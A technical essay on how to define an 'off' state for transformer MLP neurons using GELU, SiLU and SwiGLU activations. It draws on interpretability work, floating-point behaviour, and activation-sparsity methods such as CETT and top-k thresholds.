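# What it means for a transformer MLP neuron to be inactive under GELU, SiLU and SwiGLU

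## How a neuron produces its output, and what an off state would be

An MLP neuron is one hidden unit in a transformer's feed-forward layers (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs). Interpretability researchers usually describe a neuron by the inputs that activate it strongly. Sometimes they also explain an output by a neuron that was inactive, for example, by claiming that the model produced X because neuron N was off. In a network that uses the ReLU function, which returns exactly zero for every negative input, "off" means that the neuron's output is zero. Most current language models use GELU, SiLU or SwiGLU instead, and under these functions a neuron's output is almost never exactly zero.

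Suppose that neuron N, when active, lowers the score of the word X. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) cites earlier work on such "suppression neurons", which lower the scores of a specific set of tokens. To say that the model produced X because N was off is to say that N's downward push was missing. This explanation requires that N has a state in which it adds nothing, that N was in that state, and that in some other state N would have prevented X. If N was adding a small amount the whole time, then its output is one of the causes of X, and it may even have raised X's score.

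Philosophers call the general pattern causation by absence, in which something happens because something else did not happen or was not there. For example, a houseplant dies because nobody watered it. Millions of strangers also failed to water it, so theories of causation often bring in a default or expected state to pick out the absence that matters. In double prevention, an event causes an effect by stopping something that would have prevented that effect. For example, pulling the chock from under a wheel lets a cart roll downhill without pushing it. Neuroscientists call this disinhibition when it occurs in neural circuits. In a language model, an earlier component would lower N's input, N would therefore fail to suppress X, and the model would output X, but this explanation holds only if N's effect was actually absent.

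### From the residual stream to a contribution

A transformer splits text into tokens and keeps a running vector for each of them, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds something to it, and after the last layer a final matrix turns it into one score, a logit, for each possible next token. An MLP layer starts by normalising the vector. Write x for the result. A plain neuron, one without a gate, then computes:

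- its pre-activation z = w_in · x, the dot product of x with the neuron's input weights (some models add a constant, the bias);
- its activation a = f(z), where f is the nonlinear function that the model's designers chose;
- its contribution a · w_out, the neuron's output vector scaled by its activation.

The layer's total output is the sum of these contributions. *Prox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a weighted sum of output vectors in which the activations are the weights. The direction of w_out stays the same from token to token, and only a changes, in size and possibly in sign. If a = 0, the layer's sum is the same as if the neuron did not exist. If a = -0.1, the neuron still has a small effect, because it subtracts a tenth of its output vector from the residual stream.

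Gated neurons have two sets of input weights and compute two values from x, the gate value g and the up value u. The neuron applies the nonlinear function only to g, and its activation is the result multiplied by u. The names of these branches vary between papers and codebases. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) warn in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* that the matrix just before the nonlinearity is called the "up" projection in GPT-2-style models and the "gate" projection in Llama-style ones. Gerstner and Schütze call the branch that most code labels "up" the "in" branch.

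### The functions and the models that use them

Four formulas cover nearly all the cases that matter:

- ReLU(z) = max(0, z)
- GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z
- SiLU(z) = zσ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)) is the logistic sigmoid
- SwiGLU(g, u) = SiLU(g) · u

SiLU also goes by the name Swish, as the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, notes.

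In *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) began with a random on-off switch that multiplies the input z by 1 with probability Φ(z) and by 0 otherwise, so lower inputs are more likely to be dropped. At z = -1, the input gets through about 16% of the time. They then replaced the random result with its average, which is GELU. At z = -1, this average is 0.159 × (-1), or -0.159. The random version has an off state, and a neuron with a negative input is in it most of the time, but averaging removes that state. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe GELU as weighting an input by its magnitude, whereas ReLU gates it by its sign.

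The same paper coined the name SiLU and found that the function did worse than GELU but usually better than ReLU. It also gave zσ(1.702z) as a quick approximation to GELU. This equals SiLU(1.702z)/1.702, so GELU is roughly a SiLU curve shrunk by a factor of 1.7 along both axes. The match is close near zero but poor further out, where SiLU's tail is far longer.

Some older language models use ReLU, such as OPT, which Kong and colleagues used for comparison. Pythia, a suite of open research models, uses GELU without a gate, which was still the usual choice in 2022. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) reports a slightly better average score for SwiGLU than for GELU (42.95 against 42.79), but the team used GELU for its own model because SwiGLU at first ran slower. The main cause of the slowdown turned out to be an awkward layer size, and the paper recommends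 SwiGLU for future models.

Gated functions have since become standard. Shazeer introduced the main variants in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and Liu and colleagues call SwiGLU the most widely adopted of them, citing Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2, and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) adds Google's PaLM. The open OLMo models also use SwiGLU (Gerstner and Schütze, *GLUScope*, 2026). Google's Gemma is the main exception. It uses GEGLU, which has GELU in the gate instead of SiLU. An older Google model, T5-v1.1, also has a GELU gate, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026).

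### What happens below zero

The table gives each function's output at five negative inputs. For the two smooth functions, it also gives the slope, which is the rate at which the output changes as z rises.

| z | ReLU | GELU | GELU slope | SiLU | SiLU slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 0 | -0.154 | 0.133 | -0.189 | 0.260 |
| -1 | 0 | -0.159 | -0.083 | -0.269 | 0.072 |
| -2 | 0 | -0.046 | -0.085 | -0.238 | -0.091 |
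| -3 | 0 | -0.0040 | -0.012 | -0.142 | -0.088 |
| -5 | 0 | -0.0000014 | -0.0000071 | -0.033 | -0.027 |

As z decreases from zero, both smooth functions dip below zero and then rise back towards it. GELU reaches its minimum of about -0.170 at z ≈ -0.75, and SiLU reaches about -0.278 at z ≈ -1.28. This range of small negative outputs is the negative tail, and SiLU's is much longer. At z = -5, a GELU neuron outputs about minus one millionth, while a SiLU neuron still outputs -0.033, which is more than 20,000 times as large in magnitude. Treating all smooth activations as zero at z = -5 is therefore roughly right for GELU but wrong for SiLU.

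In a made-up example, N's output vector lowers the logit of X by 2 for every unit of activation, counting only the direct path from N to the logits, without later layers or the final normalisation. If N uses GELU, its activation at z = 3 is just under 3, which lowers X's logit by about 6. At z = -0.75 its activation is -0.17, which raises the logit by 0.34 and multiplies the odds of X against any token N does not affect by about 1.4. A ReLU neuron with the same input would contribute nothing. A researcher would probably describe the GELU neuron at z = -0.75 as a suppressor that was off, but it is weakly promoting X. The claim that N contributed nothing is therefore false, although most of the difference between the two states comes from the missing suppression.

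### Three properties that ReLU bundles together

For a ReLU neuron with a negative input, three things hold at once:

1. **Zero output.** The neuron adds nothing to the residual stream, so deleting it would change nothing for that token.
2. **Zero slope.** A small change in z leaves the output where it was. During training no gradient passes through the neuron either, and a ReLU neuron that receives only negative inputs can stop learning altogether.
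3. **Insensitivity to how negative the input is.** z = -0.1 and z = -50 give the same result, so an explanation can say "N was off" without saying how far off.

ReLU has all three of these properties at every negative input, so people who work with ReLU networks don't have to decide which one "off" refers to. With GELU and SiLU they do, because a neuron can have one property without another. At z = 0 the output is exactly zero, but the slope is 0.5, so a small change in the input changes the output by about half as much. The slope is zero only at the function's minimum, where the output is further from zero than at any other negative input.

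Insensitivity to the input fails more gradually, because both curves flatten when z is negative enough. A GELU neuron has almost the same output at z = -5 and z = -8. SiLU flattens only at much more negative inputs. Its output goes from -0.269 at z = -1 to -0.142 at z = -3, so what the neuron adds still depends on how negative the input is. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) describes the result as "graded sparsity", in which small inputs shrink but do not disappear. Kong and colleagues report evidence that some neurons use the negative tail.

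Because of the dip, the functions are not monotonic. SiLU returns about -0.19 at both z = -0.5 and z = -2.5, and GELU returns -0.154 at both z = -0.5 and z = -1.05. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the activation alone how strongly the input pushed the neuron down. A small increase in z also has opposite effects at the two inputs in each pair. For SiLU, it moves the output towards zero at z = -0.5 but further below zero at z = -2.5.

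This undermines an intuition that double prevention relies on, that inhibiting a neuron never makes it less off. In a ReLU network, an upstream component that lowers N's pre-activation z either reduces N's output or, once z is below zero, leaves it unchanged. With SiLU, lowering z from 0 to -1.28 takes N's output from zero to its most negative value, so more inhibition makes the neuron less off, if off means close to zero. Lowering z further brings the output back towards zero. Anyone claiming that an earlier component "switched N off" therefore has to specify where on the curve N started and ended.

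### The gated case

With SwiGLU, the activation is SiLU(g) × u, and both factors can be negative. A neuron with a negative gate value g can scale its output vector by more than one with a positive gate value, even though people tend to read negative g as closed and positive g as open. If g = -2 and u = 5, SiLU(g) is -0.238 and the activation is about -1.19. If g = 1 and u = 1, SiLU(g) and the activation are both about 0.73. The first activation is about 1.6 times as large in magnitude as the second.

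When the gate value g is negative, SiLU(g) lies between -0.278 and 0, so the activation is at most about 28% of the size of u. The formula puts no limit on u, so the activation can still be large. A negative gate therefore shrinks u and flips its sign, but it need not turn the neuron off. If the suppressor N from the earlier example were a SwiGLU neuron with g = -2 and u = 5, it would raise X's logit by about 2.4 on the direct path, multiplying the odds of X by nearly eleven. With u = -5, it would lower the logit by the same amount.

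The size of this effect depends on the gate function. In a GEGLU neuron, the kind used in Gemma, g = -2 and u = 5 give -0.046 × 5, or about -0.23, compared with 0.84 for g = 1 and u = 1. The closed gate still gives the output of smaller magnitude, and at g = -2, u would have to exceed 18 to reverse that. ReGLU, another variant from *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, computes max(0, g) · u, so it returns exactly zero for every negative gate value. The smooth gate function, rather than gating itself, therefore removes the off state.

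A gated neuron can also have a negative activation when its gate value is large and positive, if u is negative. Gerstner and Schütze stress in *GLUScope* that gated activation functions can output values of either sign and any size. Plain GELU and SiLU neurons can also have negative activations, but never below -0.170 for GELU or -0.278 for SiLU.

The three ReLU properties do not all hold together in SwiGLU, whose activation depends on both g and u. The output is exactly zero when g = 0 or u = 0. At g = 0, changes in u have no effect, but the activation responds to small changes in g with slope 0.5u. At u = 0, changes in g have no effect, but the activation responds to changes in u with slope SiLU(g). Both slopes are zero only at g = u = 0. The output is also zero there, but this is not a true off state, because the activation near that point is approximately 0.5 · g · u, a saddle. It becomes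 positive if g and u move slightly in the same direction and negative if they move in opposite directions. This is also a single point, whereas a ReLU neuron is off across half of its input range.

### Whether real arithmetic produces zeros

In exact arithmetic, GELU and SiLU neurons output zero only at z = 0, and SwiGLU neurons only at g = 0 or u = 0. For given weights, a typical input meets none of these conditions. Computers round numbers, though, so a small enough output may become zero. If that happened often at strongly negative values of z or g, these neurons would in practice have an off state like ReLU's, with an output of exactly zero.

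*Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a floating-point format with p bits for the digits of a number and q bits for its exponent. The smallest positive value is 2^(e_min - p), where e_min = -2^(q-1) + 2. For float32, the standard 32-bit format (p = 23, q = 8), this is 2^-149, about 1.4 × 10^-45. For float16 (p = 10, q = 5), it is 2^-24, about 6 × 10^-8. The 16-bit format bfloat16 has fewer digits than float16 but the same exponent range as float32, and its smallest positive value is about 9 × 10^-41.

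Going by these limits alone, float32 would keep a GELU or SiLU output nonzero down to very negative inputs. In practice, how a library writes the formula matters more. One version of GELU in the source code of fairseq, a Facebook library for sequence models, is x · 0.5 · (1 + erf(x/√2)), where erf is the error function. For strongly negative x, the erf term is very close to -1, so adding 1 to it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. In float32, the erf term rounds to exactly -1 at about x = -5.5. Below that point the computed output is zero, although the true value near that point is around 10^-7, which float32 can represent.

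The computed output loses digits well before it becomes zero. The documentation for TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, lists GELU at z = -3 as -0.00404951. The correct value is -0.00404969, and the difference is about the size of the error this subtraction would produce.

JAX, a numerical library from Google, avoids the subtraction in its exact version of GELU by using the complementary function erfc, which stays accurate even when its value is tiny. The point at which the output becomes exactly zero then depends on how the hardware's maths library computes erfc. One single-precision version, posted on NVIDIA's developer forum as *An accuracy-optimized performance-competitive implementation of `erfcf`*, sets the result to zero for arguments above roughly 10.05, or z below about -14.2. But by default JAX uses an approximation based on the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which reaches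 exact zero at about z = -5.2 in float32. The approximation is also some 10% off at z = -3, where TensorFlow's tanh version gives -0.00364.

SiLU's output stays nonzero at much more negative inputs. The kernel in Debian's *swish_op.cu*, a file from the Caffe2 library, computes z / (1 + exp(-z)). In float32, the exponential overflows to infinity when z is below about -88.7, which makes the output zero. Storing the result in float16 would raise the threshold to about z = -20, because any result closer to zero than half of float16's smallest positive value rounds to zero.

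Exact zeros at negative inputs are therefore possible in principle, but measurements suggest that they are very rare under SiLU. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.0002% of values after the activation function were exactly zero with SiLU, compared with 94.8% with ReLU. In the same comparison, the share was 79.9% for a model trained with SiLU, then fine-tuned and run with ReLU. ReLU returns zero exactly when its input is not positive, so about four fifths of the gate values in that model were at or below zero. SiLU gives nearly all such values a nonzero output.

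For GELU the thresholds are closer to zero, and exact zeros may well be more common, but they are a poor basis for defining an off state. At z = -6 the fairseq formula returns 0, while JAX's exact version, given an accurate erfc, returns about -6 × 10^-9. It would be odd if "N was off" were true of a model in one library and false of the same model, on the same text, in another. Even the pre-activation can vary between machines. Park and colleagues point out that floating-point addition gives different results in different orders and that graphics processors often sum in an order that depends on the hardware, so a dot product may be exactly zero on one machine and a tiny nonzero number on another.

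## The view that a negative pre-activation counts as off

The simplest definition of "off" for GELU and SiLU neurons is the one used for ReLU, where a neuron is on when its pre-activation z is positive and off otherwise. People who use this definition treat both functions as smooth versions of ReLU and the small negative outputs as a side effect of the smoothing.

Hendrycks and Gimpel gave some support to this view when they introduced GELU. ReLU multiplies z by a step function, which is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, and GELU replaces the step with the smooth curve Φ(z). They also pointed out that the two functions agree for very large positive or negative inputs. But they suggested that GELU's dip and curvature might help it approximate complicated functions.

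### The ReLU intuition in interpretability research

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched Pythia models, which use plain GELU, for neurons that respond to features such as French text or Go code. In an appendix on what MLP layers might be doing, they write that many of their intuitions involve thinking of GELU as "essentially the same activation as a ReLU".

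One of their examples shows what the substitution leaves out. Let x and y be 1 or 0 depending on whether each of two features is present. A neuron that computes ReLU(x + y - 1) outputs 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so it acts as a logical AND. With GELU in place of ReLU, the neuron outputs 0.84 when both are present, 0 when only one is, and -0.16 when neither is. It still picks out the case with both features, but it also distinguishes one feature from none, which the ReLU neuron does not.

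Gurnee and colleagues knew that the equivalence was a simplification. Models with GELU perform better in practice, which they thought might be because GELU is just easier to train or because models use what they call its "bowl", the region near zero where the curve is close to a quadratic. They were particularly keen to see case studies of models using the bowl. Kong and colleagues have since looked for such cases by clamping, which means setting the negative pre-activations of chosen neurons to zero.

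Two neurons could use GELU's curvature near zero to approximate a square. For small z, GELU(z) is about 0.5z + 0.4z². If one neuron receives z, another receives -z, and both have the same output vector, the linear parts cancel and the activations sum to about 0.8z². At z = 0.5, the activations are 0.346 and -0.154, which add up to about 0.191. Treating the negative neuron as off would give 0.346, nearly twice the actual sum. This circuit is hypothetical, and the example is not evidence of how often real models contain one.

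The appendix also has some evidence for treating negative pre-activations as off. Gurnee and colleagues often plotted neurons' values before GELU rather than after it, partly to avoid "an enormous spike around zero" from highly negative inputs. On many tokens, then, the inputs were negative enough for GELU to return almost zero, so treating those neurons as off, as under ReLU, is close to correct. The same inputs would make a broader spike with SiLU because it has a longer tail.

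Their ablations also support the general view, but only weakly. The researchers fixed single neurons to zero on every token and measured the model's loss, its average prediction error. Zeroing a French neuron in the 70-million-parameter model raised the loss on French text by 8% and barely changed it on other text. The neuron presumably had a negative pre-activation on most of that other text, so replacing its output with zero did little harm. The support is weak because the average loss over whole sequences can hide a large effect on a few tokens, and because they chose neurons that respond to one context and little else.

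### How the usual method builds the view in

Interpretability researchers usually start by collecting the texts on which a neuron's activation is highest and looking for what those texts have in common. If they are all French, the researchers call it a French neuron. This method describes only the top of the neuron's range. All other texts count as "not French", and the label is the same whether the pre-activation z was -0.75 or -5.

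Looking at a neuron's top activating examples can mislead even about its positive activations. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in the smallest Pythia model that responds to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were from German words beginning with "Schönhe". Top examples can therefore leave out other positive responses, and they are a poor guide to negative ones because they never include them.

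To find the tokens that push a GELU neuron furthest below zero, a researcher has to sort by pre-activation. GELU reaches its minimum at z ≈ -0.75 and rises back toward zero as z becomes more negative. If the researcher sorted by activation instead, the bottom of the list would contain tokens whose pre-activations were only slightly below zero. The tokens with the most negative pre-activations would be near the middle, because their activations are close to zero.

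Some papers use the sign of the activation to measure whether a neuron is active. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, define a neuron's activation frequency as the share of its activations that are greater than zero. GELU(z) is positive exactly when z is positive, so this definition counts every negative pre-activation as inactive. They looked for neurons that activate on the same inputs across GPT-2 models that differ only in their random starting weights. Depending on the model, between 1% and 5% of neurons met the paper's standard for being "universal".

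Zero works well as a dividing line for these universal neurons, because their pre-activations are usually negative and occasionally very positive, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to one specific feature. But Gurnee and colleagues found that the pre-activations of the other neurons, the large majority, usually have roughly the skew and tail weight of a normal distribution. A bell curve has no gap between an "on" group and an "off" group. Values just below zero are about as common as values just above it, and GELU gives them almost the same output.

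### The size of the gap from ReLU

The best argument for the view is mathematical. For positive z, ReLU returns z, while GELU returns zΦ(z), which falls short by zΦ(-z). For negative z, ReLU returns 0 and GELU returns zΦ(z). One formula covers both cases:

GELU(z) - ReLU(z) = -|z|Φ(-|z|)

The right-hand side depends only on |z|, so the gap is the same at z and -z. It is largest at |z| ≈ 0.75, where it reaches 0.17, and shrinks quickly beyond that. For SiLU, the same steps give -|z|σ(-|z|), whose magnitude peaks at about 0.28 when |z| ≈ 1.28.

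Treating negative pre-activations as zero makes no larger an error than treating positive ones as linear. Few people would object if a researcher said a GELU neuron has an activation of 3 at z = 3, though the exact value is 2.996. Saying its activation is 0 at z = -3 is wrong by the same 0.004.

*A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (Rossi, 2026) offers one way to explain the symmetry. Suppose a neuron passes on its input z only if z exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is always zero, the result is ReLU. If it is random, the average output is zF(z), where F(z) is the probability that the threshold lies below z. A normally distributed threshold gives GELU, and a logistic one gives SiLU. The gap from ReLU is then |z| times the probability that the random threshold blocks an input ReLU would pass, or passes one ReLU would block. Because both distributions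 are symmetric about zero, this probability is the same at z and -z.

Rossi also explains why GELU dips below zero. A function whose slope is Φ(z) would never decrease, but it would have to be zΦ(z) + φ(z) + C, where φ is the normal density and C is a constant. With C = 0, the function returns 0.4 at z = 0. With C = -0.4, it returns 0 there but levels off at -0.4 for very negative inputs, so a strongly inhibited neuron would always subtract 0.4 times its output vector. GELU drops the φ(z) term, so it is zero at z = 0 and approaches zero for very negative inputs, but it is negative in between. Rossi calls it ReLU-like, but "not simply a monotone smoothing of ReLU".

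Three things weaken the argument from the size of the gap.

The bound of 0.17 is small only relative to larger activations. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) describes GELU and ReLU as globally quite similar but different within a few standard deviations of zero, where most inputs lie if they follow a standard normal distribution. In a small image classifier, Rossi tested a close relative of GELU that is exactly zero below -1.25 and exactly linear above 1.25. About 89% of pre-activations fell between these limits, and only 2% fell above them. Language models may well differ, but a neuron that mostly stays in this range hardly resembles a ReLU neuron on either side of zero. Scaling a neuron's input weights and bias up by some factor, and its output vector down by the same factor, makes it more like a ReLU neuron. The same scaling would leave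 a ReLU neuron's output unchanged, so a factor of 10 shrinks the largest gap between the two neurons' outputs from 0.17 to 0.017. How closely a GELU neuron resembles a ReLU neuron therefore depends on its weights.

Errors of the same size can also make an explanation wrong to different degrees. For the suppressor N from the earlier example, at z = 0.75, the ReLU approximation gives a reduction of 1.5 when the true figure is 1.16, so it overstates the suppression but correctly shows that N suppressed X. At z = -0.75 the error is also 0.34, but the approximation gives zero and so misses that N weakly promoted X.

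The bound applies to one neuron on one token. If most pre-activations are negative, errors on the negative side are more common, and small errors from thousands of neurons can add up. Whether they matter to the model's output has to be tested.

### Training a model to do without the tail

In *Stochastic activations*, researchers at Meta looked for ways to train a model with SiLU and run it with ReLU. Models trained with ReLU perform worse than models trained with SiLU, but ReLU can make a model run faster. When ReLU returns zero, a computer can skip the weights that the zero would have multiplied, and at 90% zeros their 3-billion-parameter model ran 1.65 times as fast on a CPU. They trained models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, all with gated MLP layers.

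As a baseline, they also trained hybrid models that use one activation function below zero and the other above it. The table gives each model's loss on held-out text and code, where lower is better. Each model runs with the activation function it was trained with.

| Gate values below zero | Gate values above zero | Loss, 1.5B model | Loss, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | SiLU | 2.122 | 1.974 |
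| SiLU | ReLU (linear) | 2.124 | 1.980 |
| ReLU (zero) | SiLU | 2.151 | 2.033 |
| ReLU (zero) | ReLU (linear) | 2.161 | 2.043 |

When a model trains with a modified SiLU from the start, making the positive side linear barely reduces performance. Setting the negative side to zero accounts for most of the performance difference between SiLU and ReLU, even though it changes the output at -z by only as much as the first modification does at z.

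This could still reflect training rather than the finished model, since ReLU neurons can stop learning. In the 1.5-billion-parameter ReLU model, a large share of neurons had gate weights close to zero, which made them useless. These dead neurons accounted for some of the model's exact zeros and disappeared when the model was trained with SiLU first. A defender of the view could say that the tail helps neurons learn but is unnecessary after training, which would fit Gurnee and colleagues' suggestion that GELU may just be easier to train.

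The team's two main methods test part of that reply. In the first, they trained with SiLU and switched to ReLU for the last 5% or 10% of training steps. They did not restart the optimiser, because they considered the two functions relatively similar. The loss jumped and then recovered quickly, but this method alone did not produce a competitive model. In the second, they chose randomly during training how to treat negative gate values, applying SiLU with probability p and ReLU otherwise.

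Randomly trained models performed poorly when run with pure ReLU and no further training. With p = 0.5 and a linear positive side, so that only the treatment of negative values changed, the smaller model's loss rose from 2.145 to 2.507 and the larger model's from 1.999 to 2.889. These increases are roughly nine and thirteen times the difference in loss between training with SiLU and training with ReLU. They occurred even though the models had often received zeros in place of the negative tail during training. When the last 5% of training used ReLU, the losses were 2.148 and 2.002, almost as low as they were before the tail was removed.

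The best combination used p = 0.3 and a ReLU phase at the end. With it, the smaller model averaged 0.451 across benchmarks, compared with 0.454 for SiLU and 0.441 for ReLU. The larger model averaged 0.509, compared with 0.515 for SiLU and 0.486 for ReLU. On individual benchmarks, the smaller model did better on a set of easy science questions (0.600 against 0.568) but worse on a coding test (0.049 against 0.073). Depending on p, this method made 84.6% to 88.5% of the smaller model's values after the activation function exactly zero.

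These results show that a model can learn to do without the tail with little loss in performance, not that a model trained with SiLU ignores it. The jump in loss before the ReLU phase suggests that such a model does use the tail. But the jump doesn't prove that individual negative values carry information. Removing the tail from every neuron at once also shifts the average output of each layer, and the last training steps may mainly correct for that shift. A researcher can't justify saying "N was off" about an ordinary SiLU model by pointing to the zeros in a model that has gone through this extra training.

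### Where the argument fails for gated neurons

In a gated neuron, the up value u also multiplies the gap. The difference between SwiGLU and its ReLU counterpart, ReGLU, is

SwiGLU(g, u) - ReGLU(g, u) = -u|g|σ(-|g|)

For a fixed u, the gap between SwiGLU and ReGLU is still the same size at g and -g. But its maximum is now 0.28|u|, and |u| has no upper limit, so we can no longer assume the gap is small. If g = -1.28 and u = 10, SwiGLU gives about -2.8, while ReGLU would give 0.

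With u = 10 and g = 5, the activation is almost 50, so -2.8 is small compared with what the same up value can produce when the gate is open. That may justify calling the gate mostly closed, but it does not make the neuron's contribution to the residual stream small relative to those of other neurons, many of which may have much smaller up values.

Gating also means that the sign of the pre-activation no longer determines the sign of the activation. A plain GELU neuron has a positive activation exactly when its pre-activation is positive. For a SwiGLU neuron, the activation is positive whenever g and u have the same sign, including when both are negative. With g = -1.28 and u = -10, the activation is about 2.8, which could put the token among the neuron's strongest positive examples. A researcher who reads those examples would count the neuron as on, while one who checks the sign of g would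 count it as off.

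## The view that a neuron is off when its contribution is too small to matter

Researchers who try to make language models run faster count a neuron as inactive on a token if the model could skip it without performing noticeably worse. This definition ignores signs. A SwiGLU neuron with g = -1.28 and u = -10 is on, because its activation is about 2.8. A neuron with g = 3 and u = 0.001 has an open gate but is off, because its activation is only about 0.003.

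These researchers study activation sparsity, the share of neurons that contribute little or nothing on a given token. At 70% sparsity, the model skips 70% of its MLP neurons, and which ones it skips usually varies from token to token. When a computer generates text one token at a time, it spends much of its time moving weights out of memory, and it doesn't have to move the weights of skipped neurons.

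*ReLU² Wins* (Zhang, Song et al., 2024) extends this idea from ReLU models to models that rarely produce exact zeros. It treats a neuron as not activated if its contribution is so small that leaving it out barely changes the model's result. The paper compares such neurons to resting neurons in the brain, which still fire at a low rate but have little effect on the neurons they connect to.

### Criteria for a negligible contribution

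The table gives four criteria for when a neuron with activation a and output vector w_out is off. ε is a small positive number, and ‖v‖ is the length of a vector v (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

| Criterion | The neuron is inactive if | What the criterion measures |
|---|---|---|
| Exact zero | a = 0 | Whether the neuron adds anything at all |
| Fixed threshold | a lies between -ε and ε | The size of the activation |
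| Top k | a is not among the k largest activations in its layer, ignoring signs | The neuron's rank on that token |
| Contribution threshold | ‖a · w_out‖ < ε | The length of the vector that the neuron adds |

The first criterion is of little use for current models because exact zeros are rare in them. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, note that this has led researchers to develop different strategies for different models.

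Activations vary in size from layer to layer, so an activation of 0.01 may be negligible in one layer but not in another. *Efficient LLM Inference Using Dynamic Input Pruning and Cache-Aware Masking* (Federici, Belli and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of choosing which half of the activations in Mistral-7B to remove. A single threshold for the whole model did worse than a separate threshold for each layer or each token. Because of the variation in size, the single threshold removed too many activations in the early layers.

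The top-k criterion avoids the problem of scale, but it makes the same number of neurons inactive on every token. It also makes a neuron's status depend on the other neurons, so a neuron can go from on to off without any change in its own activation. Liu and colleagues found that layer-specific thresholds gave better benchmark scores than top-k in all eight settings they compared, by 1.8 points on average. The number of neurons that matter also seems to vary by token. With thresholds, the share of neurons skipped in a typical layer ranged from about 64% on tokens at the 10th percentile to 81% at the 90th.

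The second and third criteria also ignore the output vector. A neuron with an activation of 0.1 and an output vector of length 5 makes a contribution of length 0.5. Another with an activation of 1 and an output vector of length 0.2 makes a contribution of length 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 on the activation would drop the first neuron and keep the second, although the first contributes more.

The size of an activation is also partly arbitrary. If a SwiGLU neuron's up weights are multiplied by 10 and its output vector is divided by 10, its activation becomes ten times as large on every input, but its contribution and the model's output stay the same. This rescaling might change the neuron from off to on under a threshold on a, but it has no effect under a threshold on the contribution.

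Many papers on gated models use "activation value" for SiLU(g) alone, before the multiplication by u. A threshold on that value keeps neurons whose u is close to zero. It also drops neurons that are important because u is large, as *SGA-Sparse* (Yin and Li, 2026) points out.

Results from Liu and colleagues suggest how much this matters. Their method, Prox, uses little compute to estimate every activation, including the factor u, and then computes only the neurons with the largest estimates. They compared it with CATS, which ranks neurons by SiLU(g), and COUNTDOWN, which ranks them by u. In one setting, all three methods skipped 60% to 62% of the neurons in Qwen3-8B. The unmodified model averaged 76.1 across six benchmarks, compared with 75.7 for Prox, 73.6 for COUNTDOWN and 59.6 for CATS. The gate output, SiLU(g), was by far the worst guide, even though it is the value researchers look at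 when they ask whether a gate is "closed".

### How CETT works

To choose a threshold on the contribution, Zhang and colleagues introduced a measure called cumulative errors of tail truncation (CETT). For one layer and one token, the calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the contribution of each neuron, n_i = a_i · w_i, where w_i is its output vector.
2. Choose a threshold ε and collect all neurons with ‖n_i‖ < ε in a set D.
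3. Add up the contributions of the neurons in D and take the length of the sum.
4. Divide by the length of the layer's full output.

CETT = ‖Σ_{i in D} n_i‖ / ‖Σ_i n_i‖, where the second sum runs over all neurons in the layer. A CETT of 0.2 means that leaving out the neurons in D changes the layer's output by a vector one fifth as long as the full output.

Suppose a layer has five neurons that write to a two-dimensional residual stream, and their contributions are (3, 0), (0, 4), (0, 0.5), (0, -0.5) and (0.5, 0). With ε = 1, the last three neurons are in D. Two of their contributions cancel, so the sum over D is (0.5, 0), with length 0.5. The layer's full output is (3.5, 4), with length 5.3, so CETT is 0.5/5.3, or about 0.09.

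Now suppose that the last three neurons each contribute (0, 0.5). Each contribution is as long as before, but their sum is (0, 1.5) and the full output is (3, 5.5), so CETT is about 0.24. If the limit on CETT is 0.2, all three neurons count as inactive in the first case and none do in the second. The third neuron contributes (0, 0.5) in both cases, so whether it counts as inactive depends on what the other neurons contribute.

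Researchers set a limit on CETT and search for the largest threshold ε that stays within it. They average CETT over many tokens, so the error on a particular token can exceed the limit. *Sparsing Law* (Luo, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a binary search for each layer, on the grounds that CETT increases with ε. This isn't always true for a single token, because the output of the next neuron to enter D may partly cancel the combined output of the others.

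### What CETT showed in earlier models

Zhang and colleagues measured the contributions of all neurons in LLaMA-2 7B, a SwiGLU model from 2023. Most contributions were small, a few were large, and the average size increased with depth. Dropping the smallest 70% gave a CETT of about 0.2 and reduced the average benchmark score by about 1%. Dropping the smallest 95% reduced it by more than 5%. In *First Activations Matter* (2024), Ma, Huang and colleagues later report that the same kind of threshold lowered this model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, only from 45.83 to 45.62.

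Zhang and colleagues also trained four models with 1.3 billion parameters each, using SwiGLU, ReGLU, ReLU and ReLU² (the square of ReLU). In all four, performance was fairly stable up to a CETT of about 0.2 and then got worse. The SwiGLU model had the highest CETT at any given sparsity, so its small contributions added up to more. At 95% sparsity, the ReLU² model's CETT was only 0.2.

Luo and colleagues raised the CETT limit, rather than keeping it fixed, until the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) was 1% higher than with all neurons running, and then counted the neurons that remained. They trained gated models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, using either SiLU or ReLU in the gate, and extrapolated the results to unlimited training data. At that point, the SiLU models would need 38% to 41% of their neurons on an average token, compared with 6% to 8% for the ReLU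 models. With more training, the SiLU models needed more of their neurons and the ReLU models needed fewer.

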